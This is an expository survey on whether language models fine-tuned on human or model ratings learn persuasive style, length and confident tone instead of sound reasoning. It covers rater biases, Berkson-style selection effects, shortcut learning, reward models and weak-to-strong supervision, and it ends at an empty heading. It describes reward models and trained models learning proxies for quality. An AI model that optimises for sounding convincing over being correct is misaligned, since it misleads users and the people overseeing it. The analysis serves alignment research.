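# Surface-feature learning when models are fine-tuned on persuasive but weakly reasoned text

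## Ratings, arguments and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers often choose these examples by having people or other models rate a collection of texts, then train the model towards the texts that scored well. But people often rate an argument highly because it is fluent, confident or long, even when its reasoning is weak. A model fine-tuned on such ratings might learn to reason better, or it might only learn to write text that sounds well reasoned. Researchers disagree about how often each happens.

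### A critique that sounds right

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected texts on mostly philosophical questions, along with critiques of those texts, and scored each critique by hand from 0 to 1. One of the texts proposes a counterexample to the view, held by many philosophers since Hume, that no moral conclusion (an "ought") follows from purely descriptive premises (an "is"). Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look descriptive, since one reports what a person believes and the other says whether her beliefs are true.

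According to one critique in the dataset, the conclusion follows but the first premise "already contains an 'ought'". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, which the researchers had prompted to act as a rater, gave it 0.9.

The mistake is easy to make, because the first premise contains the word "ought" and arguments of this type usually fail because a moral claim is hidden among the premises. But the first premise only reports a belief. Somebody who thinks the marriage would be a disaster can accept it, and so can somebody who thinks there are no moral truths, just as one can agree that Tom believes in ghosts without believing in them. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Another critique in the dataset makes this point. It opens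 with almost the same sentence as the mistaken one, and the same three experts gave it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

In their more detailed scores, all three experts gave the mistaken critique full marks for clarity and for attacking a point the argument depends on. It failed on correctness and on strength (0.00, 0.00 and 0.10), which is how far it refutes what it attacks. Claude Opus 4 noted in its written reasoning that the first premise is grammatically descriptive, but still scored the critique 0.9 for strength, arguing that the content of the belief brings the moral claim in. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes on their dataset, so it is weak evidence of the model's usual accuracy. The case also doesn't show what caused the error, and they had only prompted the model, without fine-tuning it on their ratings.

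Surface features are properties of a text that a writer can change without changing its reasoning, such as clarity of phrasing, confident tone, length and layout. Substance is whether the claims are true and relevant and whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Persuasiveness and logical strength

A "strong" argument can mean one that persuades its audience or one that should. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) take this distinction from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and address the ambiguity by dividing argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical parts. According to the survey *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), researchers adopt this scheme more often than any other.

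Logical quality is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are worthy of belief, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give enough reason to draw it. Rhetorical quality is effectiveness in persuading the intended audience. It depends on clarity, emotional appeal, good order, a style that suits the subject, and how credible the author seems. Dialectical quality is reasonableness, which is how far the argument helps to settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept. This includes answering objections the author could foresee.

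Persuasiveness belongs to the rhetorical part and logical strength to the logical part. Substance is close to cogency but stricter about premises. Cogency requires only that they be rationally believable, since their truth is often unclear. Style and logic also overlap somewhat. If a text is so vague that nobody can tell what follows from what, better phrasing would also make its reasoning easier to check.

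Logical and rhetorical quality tend to go together in ordinary arguments. Three experts scored 304 arguments from a debate website on every part of the scheme, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Effectiveness correlated much less with clarity (0.35) and emotional appeal (0.31). Good reasoning may persuade people, or the experts may have given arguments they liked higher scores on everything. These figures don't show which explanation is right, partly because the experts estimated effectiveness and nobody measured whether readers changed their minds.

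On either reading, persuasiveness can serve as a proxy feature for logical strength, meaning a feature that accompanies the wanted quality in the training data but is distinct from it. Relying on a proxy feature does no harm while the two occur together, but it fails when they don't, as in the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia.

### Who rates, and what they judge

Crowd workers, paid per task through an online platform, supply most of the ratings in the larger collections. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) gathered 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters each. Ten workers judged each argument, answering yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. A worker could reasonably say yes to a sound argument or to a catchy one. *Automatic Argument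 Quality Assessment* (2019), which is the source of the question, acknowledges that the ratings should favor efficient phrasing and penalize typos, since the raters had a persuasive speech in mind.

The workers also agreed very little about quality. Gretz and colleagues report average agreement of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.83 when the workers had to say which side of the debate an argument supported, so they were reading the texts with care but differed about what makes an argument good.

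Raters for other collections answered different questions. In one of the earlier collections, a top score meant only that an argument was easy to interpret (*Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, 2022). In another, crowd workers chose the more convincing of two arguments and explained why in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into 17 reasons. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues compared 736 of those pairs with expert scores. By far the most common reason, given for 536 pairs, combines "more details, facts or examples" with "better reasoning". Another combines "credible" with "confident". Such labels therefore can't show whether the winning argument won on its substance.

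Wachsmuth's team had earlier judged that these convincingness labels measure rhetorical effect. Their comparison only partly supports that, because the workers' choices matched the experts' cogency scores as closely as their effectiveness scores (a rank correlation of 0.59 for both). The team also paid new crowd workers $0.10 per rating to score the 304 arguments on the full scheme. Plain averages of the crowd's scores agreed with the experts better on appropriateness of style (0.54) than on cogency (0.27). After a statistical correction for unreliable workers, the order reversed, to 0.26 for style and 0.38 for cogency. Lay raters therefore don't respond only to style, and their measured agreement with experts depends heavily on how a researcher combines their scores.

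Forum voters are told little about what to judge. Users of the debate site Kialo, for example, mark the impact of a claim spontaneously, without the guidelines that paid raters get. Such votes are plentiful, but as Wachsmuth and colleagues point out in their 2017 survey, popularity often doesn't match merit.

Experts can answer a much more demanding question. Cooper and colleagues asked their raters how much of a problem a critique poses for the text it attacks. In their scoring guide, they instruct raters to ignore how confidently the critique asserts its point when judging strength, and to give no credit for appeals to authority. Style still counts a little in the overall score, where insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. Rating a short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes, which is one reason collections of expert ratings are small.

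The remaining source is the judge model, a language model, trained or only prompted, that rates texts. It is cheap and will answer any question a developer asks. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) asked 12 open-weight models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, which of two arguments was better on one part of quality at a time. The best model reached a moderate agreement of 0.493 with human choices, again on a scale where 0 is chance. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so part of the shortfall may be due to the workers' errors rather than the model's.

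### Three routes from ratings into training

A developer can use rated text in three main ways. Here x is a prompt, such as a request to critique an argument, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer.

The simplest method is imitation. The developer keeps the highly rated answers, discards the rest and trains the model to reproduce what is left. Training maximises, over the answers kept,

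sum of log p(y | x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each word in a training text, given the words before it. The rating only determines whether a text is included in the training set. The training formula weights every word in the text equally, so a confident opening phrase counts as much as the step on which the argument depends.

Training a reward model makes use of the low ratings as well. A reward model learns from ratings or preference pairs to score answers, and its scores then train another model. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. If A is the better answer, B the worse one and r the score, training on pairs maximises

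sum of log P(A beats B), where P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The expression for P is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of winning. If A leads by 1 point, its probability of winning is about 0.73, and if it leads by 2 points, about 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that adds equally to both has no effect. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) uses the model to turn 41,859 pairwise judgements by crowd workers into separate rankings of 1,271 arguments for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

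Once the reward model can score answers, the developer trains the writing model by reinforcement learning. The writing model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The writing model therefore learns from the reward model's estimates of the human ratings, including any mistaken estimates, rather than from the ratings themselves.

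Direct training on preference pairs does without the separate reward model. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and changes what goes into it. The score of an answer becomes the amount by which fine-tuning has raised that answer's probability. With p₀ for the model before fine-tuning, training maximises

sum of log P(A beats B), with r(y) = β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

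where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. In words, the better answer has to gain probability relative to the worse one.

None of these formulas has a term for the reason behind a rating. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument could form a preference pair, with the correct critique marked as better. That label is right, but the correct critique is also more than three times as long as the mistaken one, so a model could fit the pair by learning to find the false step or by learning to favour longer text.

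### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from data like these. Some expect it to tend to pick up surface features, because these help predict the ratings and are easier to detect than a gap in the reasoning. Others argue that a large language model was already exposed to plenty of good and bad reasoning in its original training, so a modest number of further examples mostly teaches it to apply judgement it already has. Much depends on how often the quality of the style differs from the quality of the reasoning in the data, and on how well the model could distinguish the two before fine-tuning.

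People also disagree about whether filtering the data helps. One proposal is to rank the candidate texts in separate ways and keep only the data on which the rankings agree, meaning that they put the texts in the same order. Two items that the rankings put in opposite orders are called a discordant pair. Oesterheld's own scores would make the two critiques a discordant pair under rankings by clarity and by strength. He gave the mistaken critique 1.00 for clarity and 0.00 for strength, and the correct one 0.90 for clarity and 1.00 for strength.

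The filter is meant to remove texts that fooled only one of the rankers. But if the rankers all like fluent prose, they will agree about it, and the filter will let it through. The filter can also discard useful material. If the two rankings were for clarity and strength, it would drop the Aunt Dahlia pair, in which the clearer critique is the wrong one. Developers who want a model to learn the difference between clarity and strength could instead build training data from such pairs.

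## Why a model may learn fluency and length instead of reasoning

The argument for expecting a model to learn style has three steps. First, raters give higher scores to texts with certain surface features. Second, keeping only the best-rated texts fills the training set with those features. Third, the model tends to learn whatever is easiest to detect, which is more likely to be a confident tone than a sound inference. The evidence for these steps comes from different fields, and little of it concerns arguments, so each step needs checking separately.

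### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on tone. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions that varied the tone. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

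| Instruction on tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why they were more accurate, but not why the workers got the order backwards. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased either, but only a large bias would produce a gap like the one in the last row.

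A separate group of workers scored the same answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, so the scale partly measured persuasion, and good answers may sound more assured. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did. They also included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, so a bad overall impression had affected the factuality score.

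Experienced professionals also respond to length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and clarity of reasoning. Practising lawyers comparing two answers preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time, but it was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

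To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. On this estimate about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over tossing a coin went with length. The uncertainty is large, since the remaining share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were partly right to prefer them.

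The same doubt applies to research on student essays. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed trained raters' scores for 2,389 argumentative essays that German and Swiss students wrote in English. The students' English proficiency and background factors such as general cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. Some of that increase could come from padding, but developing an argument also takes words, and the proficiency measures didn't cover everything that makes an essay good.

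Not all raters prefer long texts. In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers a set of essays in which length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70, and they were hardest on essays that were both weak and long. The trainees may have undervalued length, or the trained raters may have overvalued it, so that a long essay really was worse than a short one with the same score. The researchers think the first explanation is more plausible, because they doubt that beginners are less biased than professionals. Either way, the direction of the effect depends on who is rating, so a developer can't assume that it favours long texts.

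None of these studies tested whether raters notice a bad inference. Psychologists who study everyday arguments find that people readily consider whether the premises are believable, but often skip checking whether the premises support the conclusion, which takes more effort. They do better when asked to rate the two separately. Spotting plain fallacies doesn't seem to take much effort. When 58 Finnish volunteers sorted short fallacies, mostly of textbook types, from reasonable arguments, they made few errors, and telling them to go by first impressions didn't significantly change that. The main analysis left out items that experts had found ambiguous or disagreed about, although including them didn't change the conclusions. But success with short textbook fallacies is weak evidence that people would notice a mistake as subtle as the one in the critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

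Ratings can also favor style because of the traits researchers choose to score. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that used language models to score argumentative essays, and found that they disproportionately scored rhetorical and linguistic traits and rarely scored logical cogency. A developer who reuses such scores would select for style even if every score were accurate.

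### What selection does to the training set

A small calculation shows how a taste for surface features carries over into the texts a developer keeps. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose each text has a value s for its substance and a value f for its surface features. Across the whole pool, s and f are independent, each follows a bell curve, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Raters score the texts by

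r = 0.4s + 0.8f + noise

where the noise is random, with variance 0.2. These raters do care about substance, but they care twice as much about surface features. The variance of r is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.2 = 1, so r correlates at 0.4 with substance and at 0.8 with surface.

The developer keeps the top tenth of texts by rating. On a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the top tenth averages about 1.75, so the texts kept average about 0.70 for substance (0.4 × 1.75) and 1.40 for surface (0.8 × 1.75). They are better reasoned than the pool, but their gain in surface is twice their gain in substance. If the developer could have ranked the texts by substance directly, the top tenth would have averaged about 1.75 for substance.

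About 23% of the selected texts have worse reasoning than the average text in the pool, while only about 2% have below-average surface features. Stricter selection improves the reasoning but not the balance between reasoning and surface features. In the top 1%, average substance rises to about 1.07 and average surface to about 2.13, which is still about twice as high.

Selection also creates a relationship between polish and reasoning that didn't exist in the pool. To get into the top tenth, a text needs a rating above about 1.28. A plainly written text can reach that only with strong reasoning or luck in the rating, while a very polished text can get in with ordinary reasoning. Among the texts kept, more polish therefore goes with weaker reasoning, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

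The size of the effect follows from how much selection narrows the ratings. Their variance drops from 1 to about 0.17, a fall of 0.83. Substance and surface lose variance in proportion to their squared weights, and the covariance between them moves from 0 by the product of the weights:

- variance of s: 1 − 0.16 × 0.83 = 0.87
- variance of f: 1 − 0.64 × 0.83 = 0.47
- covariance: 0 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.83 = −0.27

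The correlation is −0.27 divided by the square root of 0.87 × 0.47, or about −0.42.

Real ratings show the first of these effects. Fleckenstein and colleagues sorted 1,308 of their essays into three equal groups by length and compared them with the trained raters' scores. Of the 350 essays with a high score, 218 (62%) came from the longest group and 22 (6%) from the shortest. A developer who trained a model on the high-scoring essays would therefore be training it mostly on long ones. These counts can't show whether the long essays also had weaker reasoning, since nobody scored the reasoning separately.

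A model that perfectly imitated the selected texts in the illustration would average 0.70 for substance and 1.40 for surface. It would also reproduce the trade-off between them, so its most polished texts would tend to be its less well-reasoned ones. Imitation would improve the reasoning of a model that started at the pool's average, but a model that started at 1.00, for example, would reason worse while sounding better.

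Selection therefore makes a model learn style instead of reasoning only if the model learns the two at different rates.

### Why training favours the easier feature

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to rely on a feature that works on its training data but isn't the one the developer intended. For example, image classifiers often identify an object by its texture, while people use its shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. The shortcut is a proxy feature, as described above, that is easier for the model to use than the intended one.

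Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. If only predictivity mattered, a model would rely on a less predictive feature only to the extent that it added information.

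One experiment used artificial data in which every example carried two hidden numbers. The sign of the first number, the core feature, matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of the second, the shortcut, matched the label at most 90% of the time, and less often in most versions. The researchers mixed both numbers into a list of 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by increasing its contribution. They trained small neural networks on 3,200 examples, tested them on an even spread of combinations of the two numbers, and compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. The comparison matters because the two features were correlated, so even the best classifier would sometimes make some use of the shortcut.

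When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut's contribution was 64 times as large and it matched the label 85% of the time, the networks relied on it more than they should have. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

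Simplicity bias is a closely related tendency to learn simple rules when more complex ones would fit the data too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme case, in which a network could classify its data perfectly using one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but scrambling all 249 complex features made no difference, so the network had not used them.

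The findings above come from networks trained from scratch on artificial data or images. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model already trained on a large body of text. In one task, each prompt began with a score out of ten, and GPT-2 earned a reward for continuing positively if the score was above 6 and negatively otherwise. In the basic training data, the word "review" appeared before every score above 6 and before no others, so the model could earn the reward by using either the number or the word.

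Across several such tasks, the model was more likely to learn the intended feature when that feature was easy to detect. The team measured ease of detection before fine-tuning, by how quickly a classifier learned to spot each feature. They then added counterexamples to the training data, which had the misleading feature but not the intended one, such as the word "review" in front of a low score. When the intended feature was very easy to detect, the model handled these cases well without any counterexamples in training. Counterexamples had to make up 1% of the data in a task with a slightly harder feature, 5% in the task with scores out of ten, and 50% in the hardest task, which involved counting spaces.

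Even then, the model had often learned less than it seemed. Some test prompts had only the intended feature, which never happened in training. On these prompts, more counterexamples helped in the task with scores out of ten but mostly failed to help when the feature was harder. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each type of prompt it had seen. They studied one pair of features at a time, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

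For arguments, the counterexamples would be fluent but badly reasoned texts with low ratings. If most such texts fool raters, few will be labeled correctly. This explanation also assumes that reasoning is harder to detect than surface features, which is plausible. A confident tone is visible in almost any sentence, whereas finding a gap in the reasoning means comparing sentences that may be far apart. Tone and layout also look much the same across topics, so a model can learn the same pattern from every training example. Reasoning varies more, and the step that makes an argument about moral beliefs work is of little use in an argument about school funding.

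### Imitating texts and predicting scores

The three steps work differently depending on what the developer trains. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce whole texts, including any mistaken step in a well-rated critique, because nothing in the training marks that step as a mistake. The model also isn't trained on the rejected texts, so it can't compare good arguments with bad ones. It learns any feature that all the examples share, so if every text is fluent, it learns to be fluent, whether or not fluency was related to the ratings.

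It is unclear how much of the reasoning in its training text a fine-tuned model learns. A model that can't yet follow the arguments can still reproduce their vocabulary, tone and length. This concern motivates experiments in which small models imitate ChatGPT.

A reward model only has to predict which text is preferred, so it can use any feature that predicts the label. It also sees the rejected texts, and if every answer is equally fluent, it learns nothing about fluency. But preference pairs don't record which difference between the texts decided the preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building large sets of preference data, calls this a fundamental flaw and says it raises concerns about what reward models actually learn.

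In the illustration, suppose a developer draws random pairs from the full pool and marks the higher-rated text in each pair as the winner. A reward model that used only surface features would pick the winner in about 80% of pairs, one that used only substance in about 63%, and one that weighed both correctly in about 85%. A reward model that had already learned to recognise good style would therefore gain only about 5 percentage points by learning to follow the reasoning as well.

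A reward model may not learn to assess reasoning even when doing so would improve its predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. On this account, a network adopts a more complex feature only when the feature improves predictions enough to shorten the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. That reduction grows with the amount of data. A reward model fine-tuned on a small dataset might therefore learn only style. With much more data, it might also learn to assess reasoning, but it would still favor style, because the raters do.

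The lawyers' data would offer an even easier shortcut. A reward model trained to prefer the answers from the higher quality levels in *JudgmentBench* could get 99.3% of the original pairs right by counting words. Researchers have also studied length more than any other surface feature in reward models.

A reward model's mistakes can then grow in the next stage of training. An imitating model is trained to match existing texts, whose surface value averages 1.40 in the illustration, but a writing model trained on a reward model's scores has no such target. Training can keep making its answers longer until longer answers stop scoring higher or the penalty for moving away from the original model outweighs the gain.

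### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that raters err in the same direction. If they were instead careless, with no taste for surface features, r would equal 0.4s plus random noise with variance 0.84. The rating would predict substance exactly as well as before, and the top tenth would again average 0.70 for substance. But it would average 0 for surface, with no trade-off between the two. The training set would still contain bad arguments, but a model couldn't learn a consistent style from them because they don't share one.

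Careless errors are also easy to fix. If ten raters with independent errors score each text and the developer averages their scores, average substance in the top tenth rises from 0.70 to about 1.42. With the original raters, who all like the same surface features, averaging ten scores strengthens the effect of their shared bias. Average substance rises only to about 0.78, and average surface rises from 1.40 to about 1.55.

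Real ratings probably contain both types of error. The crowd workers who judged short debate arguments for Gretz and colleagues agreed barely more than chance would predict, which suggests a lot of noise or widely varying tastes. Raters can also have opposite tastes, as the trainee teachers who preferred short essays show, and these would partly cancel out in a mixed group. The results on assertive answers are the best evidence here for a shared bias, because the crowd workers' error estimates moved the wrong way as the tone changed. However, those results come from one study of fairly weak models from 2023, and the texts weren't arguments.

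The illustration also assumes that style and substance are unrelated in the pool, but people who reason well may tend to write well. If s and f have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the top tenth averages about 1.22 for substance and 1.53 for surface, so selecting on ratings gives the developer much more substance than it does when the two are unrelated. Within the selected texts, though, the correlation falls to about zero, so good style there is no longer a sign of good reasoning. And if long essays score well partly because they answer more objections, some of what the illustration counts as surface is really substance, and a model that learned to write at length in order to answer more objections would have learned something useful.

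The last assumption, that reasoning is harder for the model to detect than style, has the least direct support. None of the experiments above compared how easily a large language model detects an unsupported step with how easily it detects a confident tone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers lack a general definition of a feature, so earlier work demonstrated simplicity bias on partly artificial data, where the features are easier to specify.

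How hard a feature is to detect also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the standard version, which was trained on about 30 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned all of them on examples that fitted both a surface rule and a grammatical rule. Only the standard version preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity. Grammar is much simpler than the logic of an argument, but current models are trained on far more than 30 billion words. If that training has made bad reasoning easy for them to detect, they would need few counterexamples to learn that raters care about it, and the third step of the argument would be much weaker.

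## The opposing view: fine-tuning draws on judgement the model already has

Some researchers think large language models can recognise bad reasoning before fine-tuning. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. That text includes textbooks, proofs and forum threads in which people point out each other's mistakes, and a model that predicts it well has probably learned something about what makes a reasoning step invalid. On this view, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples adds little to what the model can do and mainly affects which of its abilities it uses. The examples can contain mistakes, as long as they point towards good reasoning more clearly than towards anything else.

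### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An early version of this view was about chat assistants. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples, most of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange.

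Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. In 43% of cases, they rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, which was widely considered the best model at the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so most of the knowledge in those answers must have come from pretraining. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the crowd workers only said which answer they preferred. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers miss many errors in assertive text, so some of the model's success may have come from its style.

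Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of examples matters. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, it scored half a point lower for helpfulness, on a six-point scale, than one trained on filtered answers. But their filters selected for both votes and style, removing answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of votes from that of style.

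Later critics accept the results but question what they show. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the results establish only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that supporters never defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It also objects that different supporters rely on different kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how much a good prompt can do without any training. It proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

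Even if the hypothesis is true, flawed examples could still do harm. If fine-tuning mainly teaches format, fine-tuning on confident, weakly reasoned arguments should teach a model to write confidently. The model might keep its ability to reason well but not use it. Its pretraining data includes both careful philosophy and campaign speeches, and fine-tuning on rhetoric could make its writing more like the speeches. Optimists therefore also need evidence that flawed examples bring out a model's better abilities.

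### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They argued that people wouldn't need to teach such a model new abilities, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". To test this, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

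1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its performance is the ceiling.

They then measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

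PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a stronger vision model that reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels. With the classifier's labels, the student reached 64.2%, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. The student had seen no image labels in pretraining, so it generalised beyond its supervisor on a task it had not previously been trained on.

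On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training formula that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, which also suggests that they already had most of the relevant knowledge.

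The results were much worse for reward models, whose task is closer to rating arguments. When students had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They may still have been able to identify good answers. The correct labels were themselves human preferences, so a student could identify the better-reasoned answer and still fail to predict which one the raters chose.

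It is also unclear how the results change as the gap between supervisor and student grows. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, but in chess they recovered less. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered on an image benchmark fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining data probably contained material similar to their language tasks, which may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

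### When students copy mistakes

It is surprising that students outperform their supervisors at all, because training rewards them for matching the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a student would copy every mistake and its PGR would be 0. A line of theory summarised in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) expresses this as an inequality:

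student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder, ideally small. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than ε. It also relies on assumptions, often including that the student can represent the truth. Without such assumptions, the student's predictions could differ from the supervisor's labels and be wrong.

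*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why students don't fit the labels perfectly. The student may have greater capacity than the supervisor, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before it learns the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long, and adds that the supervisor has to be fairly accurate.

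Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which suggests that another model's mistakes are hard for a pretrained model to learn from limited data.

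If so, the type of mistake should matter. Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of artificial labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions. In one version they reversed the labels on random questions, and in another on the longest questions. Students learned the length-based errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

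They also made the supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy by ending every question with a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct". They trained the student on those same verdicts. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. When training included the term that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

A preference for long or confident text is probably much easier to copy than a small language model's mistakes. Pretraining may make this worse, because a model that has read so much human writing will have learned what impresses people as well as what makes a sound argument. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about future models, which they expect to be very good at predicting what people will think and say.

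However, a model that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning the model on the weak supervisor's labels raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 72% to 78%, so the correct answers became easier to extract even though some of the labels were wrong. But the classifiers needed correct labels to train on, which a developer with only biased ratings doesn't have.

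### Training on corrupted reasoning

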